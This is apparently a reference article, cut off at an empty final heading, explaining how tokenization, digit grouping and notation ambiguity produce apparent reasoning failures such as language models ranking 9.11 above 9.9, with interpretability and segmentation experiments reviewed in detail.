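# Tokenization and notation ambiguity as causes of apparent reasoning failures in language models

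## How text reaches a model, and how one string can mean several things

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly producing a likely next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models and sometimes fail questions that a schoolchild can answer. In the best-known case, from July 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. TechNode, citing the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reported that both got it right once users added that they meant "in terms of numerical value".

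The question grew out of the 13 July episode of the singing contest *Singer*, in which the Chinese singer Sun Nan finished just ahead of the American Chanté Moore, with 13.8% of the audience vote to her 13.11%. Some viewers protested that Moore had the larger share. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI* reports that 8% of the 5,191 people in one online poll took 13.11 for the larger number. Yicai then asked 12 leading models whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, and eight chose 9.11. On X, Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside of Scale AI drew attention to the same mistake, and The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the models that made it. The reports disagree about ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which failed in Yicai's test but answered correctly in The Star's account. None of them mentions repeated trials, so eight out of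 twelve is a rough count.

The five-word clarification that helped GPT-4o and Kimi specified what 9.9 and 9.11 meant without changing the strings, which suggests that the models had misread the notation. But it also gave them a second attempt, and most of the models in Yicai's test corrected themselves when reporters merely challenged the first answer. The July reports don't have enough information to separate the effect of clarifying the notation from the effect of a second attempt.

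### One string, several conventions

A convention is a rule that determines what a written form means, such as using a point as the decimal mark or writing the day before the month. The strings 9.9 and 9.11 are valid under several conventions, most of which put 9.11 after 9.9.

| Convention | 9.9 | 9.11 | Larger or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | nine and nine tenths | nine and eleven hundredths | 9.9 |
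| Software version | ninth update of version 9 | eleventh update of version 9 | 9.11 |
| Date, month first | 9 September | 11 September | 9.11 |
| Date, day first | 9 September | 9 November | 9.11 |
| Chapter and verse | chapter 9, verse 9 | chapter 9, verse 11 | 9.11 |

In every row but the top one, the point separates two whole numbers, so a reader compares 11 with 9. In a decimal, the point marks place value, so a reader compares 11 hundredths with 90 hundredths. Notation ambiguity occurs when one string has different meanings under different conventions and the context does not settle which applies. Whether the July question was ambiguous in this sense is debatable. People ask which of two dates is later and which of two numbers is bigger, so the wording suggests decimals, and it seems fair to call 9.11 the wrong answer, but the wording does not rule out version numbers.

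Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, repeated an explanation then circulating online for why models say 9.11 is larger than 9.9. According to this explanation, the models found that 9 equals 9, then compared 11 with 9 as whole numbers, which is how version numbers are ordered. A model would answer 9.11 if it read the strings as version numbers, but also if it read them as decimals and compared them incorrectly, so the answer alone doesn't show which happened.

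A correct answer can mislead in the same way. Sixth Tone found that ChatGPT did better when the question paired 13.11 with 13.80 instead of 13.8. The extra zero makes the decimals easier to compare, but it also makes the whole-number rule give the right result, since 80 is larger than 11.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

Computers store text as bytes. An English letter or a digit takes one byte, and most Chinese characters take three. Before text reaches a model, a fixed program called the tokenizer groups these bytes into tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole word, and replaces each token with an identifying number. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the word "the" becomes the number 1169. That number doesn't contain the letters t, h, e, so the model has to learn how its tokens are spelled indirectly, from other text in its training.

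Most current tokenizers get their list of tokens from byte-pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words. Byte-pair encoding builds words from smaller pieces, so a system can represent any word.

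The method has a learning stage and a cutting stage. In the learning stage, the program splits a body of text into its smallest units, counts every pair of neighbours, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate it with a text of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. Each word carries an end mark, written here as a dot. The program learns four merges, in this order:

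1. r and · become r·
2. l and o become lo
3. lo and w become low
4. e and r· become er·

Each of these pairs occurs twice in the four words. Other pairs, such as w and e, also occur twice at the start, and the choice among tied pairs is arbitrary.

In the cutting stage, the tokenizer applies the merges to new text in the order it learned them. For example, "lower", which is not among the four words, starts as l, o, w, e, r, ·. The merges turn this into l, o, w, e, r·, then lo, w, e, r·, then low, e, r·, and finally low, er·, so the word reaches the model as two tokens. Sennrich and colleagues started from letters. Present-day tokenizers usually start from the 256 possible bytes and learn far more merges; the one for GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens. Tokenizers choose merges by how often pairs occur, not by meaning, though some frequent pieces, such as "er", happen to be meaningful.

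This gives inconsistent results for numbers. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokenizer has a single token for 710 but not for 711. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI made the splits regular with a rule that cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The number 8302080 becomes 830|208|0, although a person would group it as 8,302,080.

The difference matters for addition. Suppose the task is 8302080 + 3529456. The second number becomes 352|945|6, so the leading tokens, 830 and 352, both represent ten-thousands. The sum, 11831536, has one more digit, so it becomes 118|315|36 and its leading token represents hundred-thousands. The answer's tokens therefore don't line up with those of the numbers being added. Typing commas into the numbers forces grouping from the right, which keeps the tokens aligned.

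Developers tokenize numbers in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one to three digits.

### Many ways to cut the same string

The list of tokens nearly always allows a string to be cut in more ways than the one the tokenizer produces. In GPT-2's list, "the" is token 1169, but "th" and "e" (400, 68) also spell it, as do "t" and "he" (83, 258). Each way of cutting a string is a segmentation. The one the tokenizer produces is the canonical segmentation, and all others are non-canonical. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, test whether a segmentation is canonical by turning the tokens back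 into text, running the tokenizer on that text, and checking whether the same tokens come out.

The number of segmentations grows very fast with length. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap is either a cut or not, so there are up to 2^(n−1) segmentations, depending on which pieces are in the list. The word "cat" with the space before it has at most eight. Vieira and colleagues note that "Hello, world" has hundreds. Training text contains only the canonical segmentation, but an experimenter with direct access to a model can feed it any of the others without changing a character of the question.

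The usual explanation for the 9.11 mistake, that it comes from how the tokenizer splits the numbers, is plausible for tokenizers with a token for 11 but fits Qwen models badly. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the tokenizer often splits 9.11 into 9, point, 11 and 9.9 into 9, point, 9, and the model compares the last tokens. But a Qwen model receives 11 as two separate tokens, 1 and 1. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints the written reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model of that family, on whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The reasoning correctly treats the whole parts as equal, then concludes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Comparing only the first digits after the point, 1 and 8, would have given the right answer. Something other than the tokenizer's split must have joined the two digits into an eleven, and experiments on individual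 neurons have since looked for it inside models.

### Four kinds of error

Researchers usually classify such mistakes as reasoning failures. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) counts a response as a reasoning failure if it departs significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". It divides these failures into fundamental failures, which stem from how models are built and affect many tasks, limitations in particular applications, and robustness issues, where small changes to a question change the result. Failures in counting and basic arithmetic are both classed as fundamental. The survey lists tokenization among the likely causes of counting failures, along with how models encode position and the make-up of their training data.

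The definition is based only on the output, which is reasonable for a survey because the inner workings of models remain largely opaque. Under this definition, a model fails in the same sense whether it never had usable access to a word's letters or had them and miscounted. A finer division helps identify what went wrong.

A *segmentation error* is a wrong answer that disappears when the same text is split into tokens differently. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, sums such as 8492079913 + 4877278482. The model got many of them wrong when the digits were grouped in threes from the left, which is the canonical segmentation, and got many more right when they were grouped in threes from the right.

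A *convention error* is a wrong answer that would be right under another convention for the same string. Saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 is an example, because 9.11 comes after 9.9 when the strings are versions or dates. The term describes the answer and does not imply that the model had versions in mind.

A *computation error* is a wrong answer that a model gives even though the input was accessible and it applied the intended convention. Song and colleagues reprint an example in which a model was asked to count the letter a in the sequence "a a b b a c c d a" and answered three instead of four. The spaces keep the letters apart and the question has only one reading, which leaves the counting itself as the source of the error. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also make computation errors. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's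 o1 numbered the a's in a longer string one by one and reached 27 instead of 26.

A *scoring error* occurs when a test marks a model's correct answer wrong because the answer key or the program that reads answers is faulty. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. A widely used scoring program for MGSM deletes all commas, treats any point as a decimal mark and strips the zeros after it. French writers may use a point to separate thousands, so if a model answers 2.000 in French, meaning two thousand, the program reads it as 2 and marks it wrong.

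These kinds of error can overlap, because each is defined by a change that would have corrected the answer, and more than one change may do so. If a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9 but stops doing so when it receives the digits one by one, the mistake is both a convention error and a segmentation error. A low score can also result from several separate faults. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.0% on the French part of MGSM with the standard scoring program. Using a version that could read French numbers added 10 points, and correcting mistranslated or unclear questions added another 8.4, leaving 1.6 of the original 20 points of error.

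### Measuring how much a cause explains

A gain in accuracy is hard to interpret without the starting point. Ten points are a modest improvement for a model that gets 40% right and a large one for a model that gets 85% right, since the latter had only 15 points to gain. The measure used throughout is therefore the share of errors recovered:

share of errors recovered = (accuracy after the change − original accuracy) / (1 − original accuracy)

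The share is 0 when the change makes no difference, 1 when it removes every error, and negative when it lowers accuracy. In the arithmetic test by Zheng and colleagues, which used 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped from the right. The share is (0.702 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.337 / 0.635, or about 53%, so changing the grouping removed roughly half of the errors. This is a net figure, since some sums may have gone from right to wrong, and there are further objections to reading it as the share of errors that a cause explains. Zheng and colleagues report the gain in percentage points. This reference calculates the shares from the accuracies that the studies published.

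At the end of 2026, the strongest models prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most studies of the errors described here tested older or much smaller models. Singh and Strouse used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Zheng and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Even *SemVerBench*, a September 2026 test of version-number rules, reports results for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had by then replaced with stronger models. The error rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how often current models make the same errors.

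## Looking inside models that misjudge 9.8 and 9.11

To find out why a language model ranks 9.11 above a number like 9.8, researchers need to read and alter its computations while it answers. They can do this only with models whose weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are public. Much of the research therefore uses one small open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This research provides evidence about three explanations of the mistake.

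| Explanation | What goes wrong | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The tokenizer delivers 11 as one unit, which hides that its digits are tenths and hundredths | The answer changes while the tokens stay the same, or models with one-digit tokens make the same mistake |
| Convention | The model reads the strings as versions, dates or verses | The model makes the mistake while treating the strings as decimals |
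| Whole-number | The model takes the strings for decimals but compares 11 with 8 as whole numbers | Suppressing the model's associations with versions, dates or verses corrects the answer |

The explanations can overlap. A token for 11 might make a model more likely to compare 11 with 8, and different models might fail for different reasons. Since the convention and whole-number explanations predict the same answers, telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model or from its written reasoning.

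### The token explanation

Aoxin Ni's August 2026 review, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, sets out the token explanation in full. Ni separates two abilities: turning a written number into an internal representation that preserves its size and order, and carrying out arithmetic procedures on it. The 9.11 mistake is a failure of the first, because a token's identifying number carries no information about size. Ni also attributes poor number skills partly to training text, in which round numbers, common dates and small whole numbers are far more frequent than long numbers.

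Ni tested three recent model families, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. Claude compared decimals with at least 90% accuracy up to much greater lengths than the other two, while Gemini was better at counting digits. The review attributes these differences to the tokenizers, but the models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

Another of the review's results fits the token explanation somewhat better. When Gemini 3 reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy on longer numbers rose by 29 points on arithmetic procedures but by only 9 points on tasks that depend on reading numbers correctly, including comparison. One would expect this if reasoning can make up for a weak procedure but not for misreading the input. But the models were already better at the reading tasks, so they had less room to improve.

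Evidence is firmer that the way a tokenizer splits numbers affects what a model learns. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.9 billion parameters from scratch, using tokens of one, two or three digits. The models with one-digit tokens learned best, and they still did much better than the others on numbers longer than those in training. These experiments covered addition and multiplication, so they don't show that tokenization causes errors in comparing numbers.

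Some of Google's Gemma models, like Qwen2.5-7B, make the mistake without having a token for 11. Gemma models have one token per digit, according to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), which classifies model families by their published vocabularies. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked two small Gemma models whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, they were wrong 85% and 80% of the time. Afterward, they were wrong 10% and 5% of the time. These figures are rough at best, since Sandoval reports ten runs per model and ten runs cannot produce an error rate of 85%. Still, one-digit tokens evidently did not prevent the mistake in the untuned models.

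The token explanation also assumes that a model has no access to the digits inside a token. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested this with Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. They asked it to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. If the model had compared the numbers by size alone, it should have done best when the hundreds digit differed, because those numbers are at least 100 apart. It did worst there, with 8% errors, against 3% for the tens and 6% for the units. This suggests that the model represents a number digit by digit even when the number is a single token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly describes separate pathways for different digit positions when models with multi-digit tokens add and subtract. Such a model probably represents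 the token 11 as two separate digits, which is the information it needs to apply place value.

Further training can also improve comparison without any change to the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of number tasks, and after only 800 training steps it matched or beat GPT-4o at picking the larger of two numbers. With 38-digit numbers in scientific notation, the fine-tuned Llama scored 98% and GPT-4o 37%, although both models group digits in threes. Yang and colleagues conclude that a lack of variety in the training data may be the main limit on many such tasks. Three-digit tokens may well make comparison harder to learn, but models can still learn it.

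### Switching off neurons for Bible verses

The research organisation Transluce carried out the most direct test of the convention explanation and reported it in *Monitor* (Meng, Huang et al., 2024), which introduces a tool for inspecting a model's internals.

The experiment relied on neurons, small units inside a model that each produce a number for every token the model processes. A neuron may be most active on text about a particular subject, which gives a clue to its role. In a companion piece, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a second language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Researchers can search the descriptions for all the neurons connected with a subject and then switch those neurons off.

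Meng and colleagues gave Llama 1,280 number comparisons. It got 55% right, but 100% when both numbers had a single digit after the decimal point. When they switched off 500 neurons tied to Bible verses, accuracy rose to 76%. When they switched off random neurons instead, accuracy stayed between 54% and 57%, so the improvement depended on which neurons were switched off.

The share of errors recovered is (0.76 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.21 / 0.45, or about 47%. For the random neurons, the share is between −2% and 4%.

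Neurons operate after tokenization, so Llama received the same tokens whether the Bible neurons were on or off. Turning them off still removed nearly half of its errors. For those comparisons, the tokens must have contained enough information for a correct answer, and the error arose later in the computation. The experiment doesn't rule out that the token 11 activates those neurons, in which case tokenization would still contribute to the errors. But it is evidence against a purely token-based account, in which the place value is lost before the model processes the tokens.

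Meng and colleagues raise several cautions about the result. The verse neurons may distract the model from the comparison without making it read 9.11 as a verse. The choice of neurons may be overfitted to these particular comparisons and work less well on others. Neurons also often have several roles, so some of the 500 may do more than their descriptions suggest. For instance, if some respond to any pair of whole numbers with a mark between them, switching them off would interfere with whole-number comparison as well as the reading of verses.

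A consistent rule can produce the original score of 55%, even though that score is close to what a model would get by guessing between two answers. There are 801 possible comparisons between a decimal part with one digit (1 to 9) and one with two (10 to 99), if the whole parts are equal and ties such as .5 and .50 are left out. A model that always picked the number with two digits would be right in 441 of them, or 55%, because it would be right about pairs such as .85 and .3. A model would make these choices if it read every number as a verse or compared the digits after the point as whole numbers. The match with Transluce's figure may be a coincidence, since the score depends on which pairs are in the test.

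### The same question in different formats

Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger and found that the answer depended on the layout of the prompt. The model was wrong in 95% of runs in its official chat format, and in every run when the letters Q and A introduced the question and the answer. It was right in every run when the question was followed only by the word "Answer".

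Sandoval then looked for where the model's processing of the formats diverges. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which process the text one after another. Each layer has 32 attention heads, parallel units that pass information between tokens. Sandoval recorded the output of the attention heads in layer 10 during a successful run and copied it into a failing run, which corrected the answer. Doing the same in layer 9 or layer 11 did not correct it. Copying layer 10's output from a failing run into a successful one made the right answer wrong. Any eight of the layer's sixteen even-numbered heads were enough to correct the mistake, but no combination of odd-numbered heads worked.

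These results are less solid than they look. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times with randomness turned off, which should give the same answer every time, so the 1,000 runs are little more than one observation. A 95% error rate is also hard to explain under those conditions. The main text lists the layout with Q and A as always failing, but an appendix lists the same layout as always succeeding. The text also claims that the repair worked for four out of five pairs of numbers, but the accompanying table shows it working for only one.

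If the basic finding holds, it counts against a purely token-based account, as Transluce's experiment does, because the digits are the same in the successful and failing formats. It is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the convention explanation, since none of the three formats indicates whether the numbers are decimals, versions or verses. The model seems to have both a right and a wrong way of handling the question, and features of the prompt unrelated to numbers help determine which one it uses.

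Of the five pairs, only 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11 produced the error. The model correctly ranked 8.7 above 8.12 in both formats tested, although all three explanations predict as much trouble with 8.12 as with 9.11. The date of the September 11 attacks may give 9.11 associations that 8.12 lacks, but this wouldn't explain the failure with 10.11. Sandoval suggests that the repair failed for 10.11 because the tokenizer treats it differently. This seems unlikely, because Llama 3.1 keeps up to three digits together, as *IGC* (2025) found, so 10.11 becomes 10, point, 11, just as 9.11 becomes 9, point, 11. Five pairs are too few to settle which numbers cause the mistake. Transluce's much larger set suggests that the mistake is common among numbers with decimal parts of different lengths.

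### What hidden states contain and what models answer

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right one. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) showed models one worked example, then asked them which number was larger in pairs where one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Each number has only one meaning, so notation ambiguity plays no part.

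The researchers also trained probes to predict, from the models' hidden states at the end of the question, which of the two numbers was larger. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes for a token at a given layer, and a probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from it.

| Model | Accuracy of the model's answers | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of the answers after fine-tuning |
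|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The gap between the first two columns is large, but the probes learned from 8,000 training examples, while the models were given only one. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, whatever the two numbers were, apparently because the second number was correct in the worked example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in that example, Llama-2-7B switched to always giving the first. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model understands numbers.

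Fine-tuning the models on the same training set as the probes makes the comparison fairer. It raised average accuracy across the seven open models in the study from 57.3% to 91.6%, cutting errors by 80%, and Llama-3.1 became more accurate than its own probe. The information was accessible to the models, and most of the original errors came from not using it when answering. By the definitions used here, these look more like computation errors than errors caused by inaccessible input. However, the researchers point out that a probe shows what a model represents, not what it uses.

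It is uncertain how far this carries over to 9.8 and 9.11. Yuchi and colleagues mention that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, which seems to contradict Transluce's 55% for the same Llama model. The likely reason is that Yuchi and colleagues drew random numbers with two to nine digits before any decimal point, so two numbers would rarely have the same whole part. A model could nearly always answer correctly without comparing the digits after the point.

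The probes also suggest why pairs such as 9.8 and 9.11 are hard. Yuchi and colleagues used probes to estimate the size of each number, as well as to test which was larger. The estimates were too imprecise to rank two numbers that differed by less than about 15%, and 9.8 is only about 8% larger than 9.11. A rough estimate of size would therefore not be enough, and the model would have to use the digits.

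Relying on digits is also risky because numbers that look alike can be far apart in value. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) describes a test in which a model needs a chemical at a concentration of 785 parts per million and must choose between test tubes with 791 and 685. The 791 tube is much closer in value, but 685 shares more digits with 785. All the models tested sometimes chose 685, and the Llama-3.1 models did so considerably more often than the others. The unit rules out reading 785 as a version, date or verse, so models can evidently mishandle digits without confusing one convention with another.

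### Comparing 11 with 8

The written answer from Qwen2.5-7B in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* is the clearest evidence for the whole-number explanation. The answer labels the task a comparison of "decimal numbers" and then ranks .11 above .8. Because it names the decimal convention but gets the comparison wrong, the error is one of computation as well as convention. We can explain it without assuming a token for 11 or a reading of the strings as verses.

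The researchers chose this single answer to illustrate a failure, and a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. The verse neurons that Transluce identified could influence a model even when it writes only about decimals. The researchers' remedy also bypassed the problem by training Qwen2.5-7B to use tools. The model then wrote a line of code to compare the two numbers and reported the result, 9.8.

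A smaller model, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B*, succeeded without a tool. It is a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, built on a Qwen model. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) prints the model's answer to whether 8.11 or 8.9 is greater. The model rewrote 0.9 as 0.90, compared it with 0.11 and correctly chose 8.9. As with 13.80 in Sixth Tone's test, the whole-number rule also gives the right answer once the zero is added, so the model may still have been comparing whole numbers.

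The same paper includes an answer from a version of the model that the researchers had trained to reason more briefly. This version compared only the tenths digits, 9 and 1, and chose 8.9. This method does depend on place value. The two methods give the same result for 8.11 and 8.9, so a test that recorded only the final answers would not have revealed the difference.

Schoolchildren make the same mistake, and education researchers were studying it long before language models existed. They call the habit of applying whole-number rules to fractions and decimals "whole-number bias," and Yujing Ni and Yong-Di Zhou reviewed the research on it in *Educational Psychologist* in 2005. *MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of student misconceptions written as computer programs, draws on their review and on earlier research into children's errors with decimal fractions. Children see the digits directly,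 so the mistake can arise without a tokenizer, but it may have a different cause in a model. A child who ranks 9.11 above 9.8 may not yet have learned what the places after the point mean, whereas Llama, on Sandoval's evidence, can rank them correctly when the prompt has a different layout.

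## Experiments that change only the segmentation

Rewording or reformatting a question changes both its text and its tokens, so either change could explain a better answer. A more direct test for a segmentation error gives the model the same characters in a non-canonical segmentation. If the model runs without randomness and a wrong answer becomes right, the new segmentation caused the change, as the definition of a segmentation error requires.

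The test needs a model that accepts tokens directly, which in practice means one with public weights. Companies that sell access to a model often accept only text, so the earliest experiments on digit grouping had to change the token boundaries indirectly.

### Long addition

The idea of regrouping digits to improve a model's arithmetic comes from Singh and Strouse. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accepted only text, so they used commas to force grouping from the right. Each model received 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples before each one. With the commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Errors fell by 91% for GPT-3.5 (from 22 to 2) and by 93% for GPT-4 (from 14 to 1), although the samples were small.

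Adding commas changes the text as well as the segmentation, and the models might have done better because numbers with commas are a familiar format. Singh and Strouse therefore tried other separators with GPT-3.5, including the unusual form 8#302#080, and accuracy was about as high as with commas. Separators also add tokens, which alone might have helped because a model performs some computation for every token. To test this, they placed the separators after every three digits from the left, which adds tokens without changing the grouping. Accuracy did not improve, and often fell. These controls make it likely that the improvement with commas came from where the numbers were split.

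The pattern of errors supports this. In a larger set of 1,300 additions, GPT-3.5 with the ordinary left-hand grouping got 56 of 900 wrong when the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers, and 367 of 400 wrong when it had an extra digit. In nearly all of the latter failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. More carries make addition harder for people, but the number of carries had no clear effect here.

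One of the sums that Zheng and colleagues later gave to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why an extra digit causes trouble: 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395.

| Grouping | Number | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 8492079913 | 849 | 207 | 991 | 3 |
| From the left | 4877278482 | 487 | 727 | 848 | 2 |
| From the left | 13369358395 | 133 | 693 | 583 | 95 |
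| From the right | 8492079913 | 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 |
| From the right | 4877278482 | 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 |
| From the right | 13369358395 | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |

With the digits grouped from the right, the sum works like column addition, three digits at a time:

1. 913 + 482 = 1395, so the last token is 395, with 1 to carry.
2. 079 + 278 + 1 = 358, with nothing to carry.
3. 492 + 877 = 1369, so the token is 369, with 1 to carry.
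4. 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

Each token of the answer depends on the two tokens above it and at most a carry.

With the digits grouped from the left, the same procedure gives 5, then 839 with 1 to carry, then 935, then 1336. Joining 1336, 935, 839 and 5 gives the right answer. But the tokenizer also groups the answer's eleven digits from the left, as 133, 693, 583 and 95. The first token holds only three digits of 1336, so the 6 moves into the second token, before the 93 of 935, and every later token also mixes digits from two columns. That 6 is the answer's fourth digit, which GPT-3.5 almost always got wrong. If the answer had ten digits like the numbers being added, its groups would line up with theirs, which explains why the model did well in those cases.

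Zheng and colleagues made the same change without adding commas or otherwise altering the text, by giving Llama the digits already grouped from the right. This removed about 53% of Llama's errors. That is well below the 91% and 93% for OpenAI's models, but Llama is a small model, and its test used longer numbers and included subtraction.

The grouping of the answer may also have limited the gain. Zheng and colleagues observe that models usually answer in canonical tokens even when the question is tokenized differently. If Llama did so here, it read numbers grouped from the right but wrote its answer grouped from the left, so the columns still didn't line up. Singh and Strouse found that the more closely GPT-3.5 followed examples with this mismatch, the worse it did.

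Models can also regroup the digits themselves. When worked examples led GPT-3.5 to copy out the problem with commas before solving it, it did almost as well as when the problem already had commas. Adding commas only to the answer helped much less. A reasoning model could regroup digits in a similar way while writing out its steps, so segmentation may affect it less. Among OpenAI's later models, the effect of segmentation was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model.

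Some errors in addition remain however the digits are grouped, and these look like computation errors. A model writes a sum from left to right, so it must produce each digit before the lower digits that determine the carry. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, which suggests that nothing carries into the hundreds. But the units add up to 12, which carries 1 into the tens and then 1 into the hundreds, so the answer is 402 and its first digit is 4 rather than 3. Such cases become more common as the number of addends grows, and all the models in the study, whatever their size or tokenizer, had trouble adding several numbers.

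At least one developer has built a tokenizer that groups digits from the right. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer cuts 1234567 into 1|234|567, and cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. It is less clear whether such changes are worthwhile overall. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* compared ordinary byte-pair encoding with three alternatives, one of which was retraining models to use a chosen digit grouping. None of the three offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than byte-pair encoding.

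### Familiar words in unfamiliar tokens

Zheng and colleagues also tested a larger change than regrouping digits, splitting the whole question into tokens that models have almost never seen together. They used three small models and 20 benchmarks covering school mathematics, science exams, trivia and common sense. In the random condition, they split the canonical tokens into smaller ones, with every possible split equally likely. In the character condition, every character was a separate token. The table gives the average percentage of its original score that each model kept.

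| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures are surprisingly high for input so unlike the training text. They are evidence that a tokenizer does not completely hide spelling from a model, since a model that had learned nothing about how its tokens are spelled could not connect c, a, t with "cat". The models that scored higher initially also kept more of their scores.

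The percentage of the original score that a model keeps understates the damage from random segmentation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 81.2%. It kept 93% of its score, but its error rate rose from 12.7% to 18.8%, an increase of almost half. The share of errors recovered, the measure used here, is therefore −48%.

Two small tests with 500 common words suggest that Llama processes an unusually segmented word much as it does a word with a typing error, in that it can identify the intended word but cannot tell that it is spelled correctly. Llama could repeat 92.0% of the words when it received them in unusual tokens, so it evidently recognised them. But when it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair, with the misspelled word in ordinary tokens and a correct word in single characters, it was right only 55.8% of the time, compared with 50%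 for guessing.

This tolerance comes mostly from post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. Before instruction tuning, models given a question split into single characters tended to produce garbled text such as "haviin", as if continuing a badly spelled document, but afterward they answered in normal English. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) followed OLMo-2 7B through training on a programming benchmark and likewise found that post-training was mainly responsible. Safety training may carry over unevenly to unusual segmentations.

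Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked for the same weakness in what models write. They put 5% of the content words in news articles in square brackets and asked open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace only those words. They sorted more than 11,000 attempts into three outcomes: a new word, the same word in the same tokens, and the same word in different tokens, which they call a phantom edit. For instance, a model might receive "unbelievable" as one token and return it as "un", "bel" and "ievable". They interpret this as the model mistaking a change of tokens for a change of word, and think part of what looks like poor reasoning comes from the tokenizer.

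The phantom edits may have a simpler explanation. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of them exchanged a single token for another single token. Tokenizers often have two tokens for the same word, one with a space before it and one without, and Ayoobi and colleagues identify swaps between such pairs as a main source of phantom edits. The brackets may cause many of these swaps. A word straight after an opening bracket has no space before it, so it usually has a different token there than in running text. A model could therefore produce a phantom edit just by copying the word and keeping or dropping the brackets, without mistaking anything.

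Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, which reduced phantom edits to between about 0% and 5% of attempts. Most models also left fewer words unchanged in the ordinary way. The researchers conclude that the models already had the ability to find a new word and that the tokenizer's duplicates had suppressed it. But blocking those tokens also makes it harder to copy the word, and a model that can't copy a word has to write something else. The result therefore shows that the models could do the task, but it is weak evidence that tokenization was the reason they didn't.

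### Gains from finer cuts

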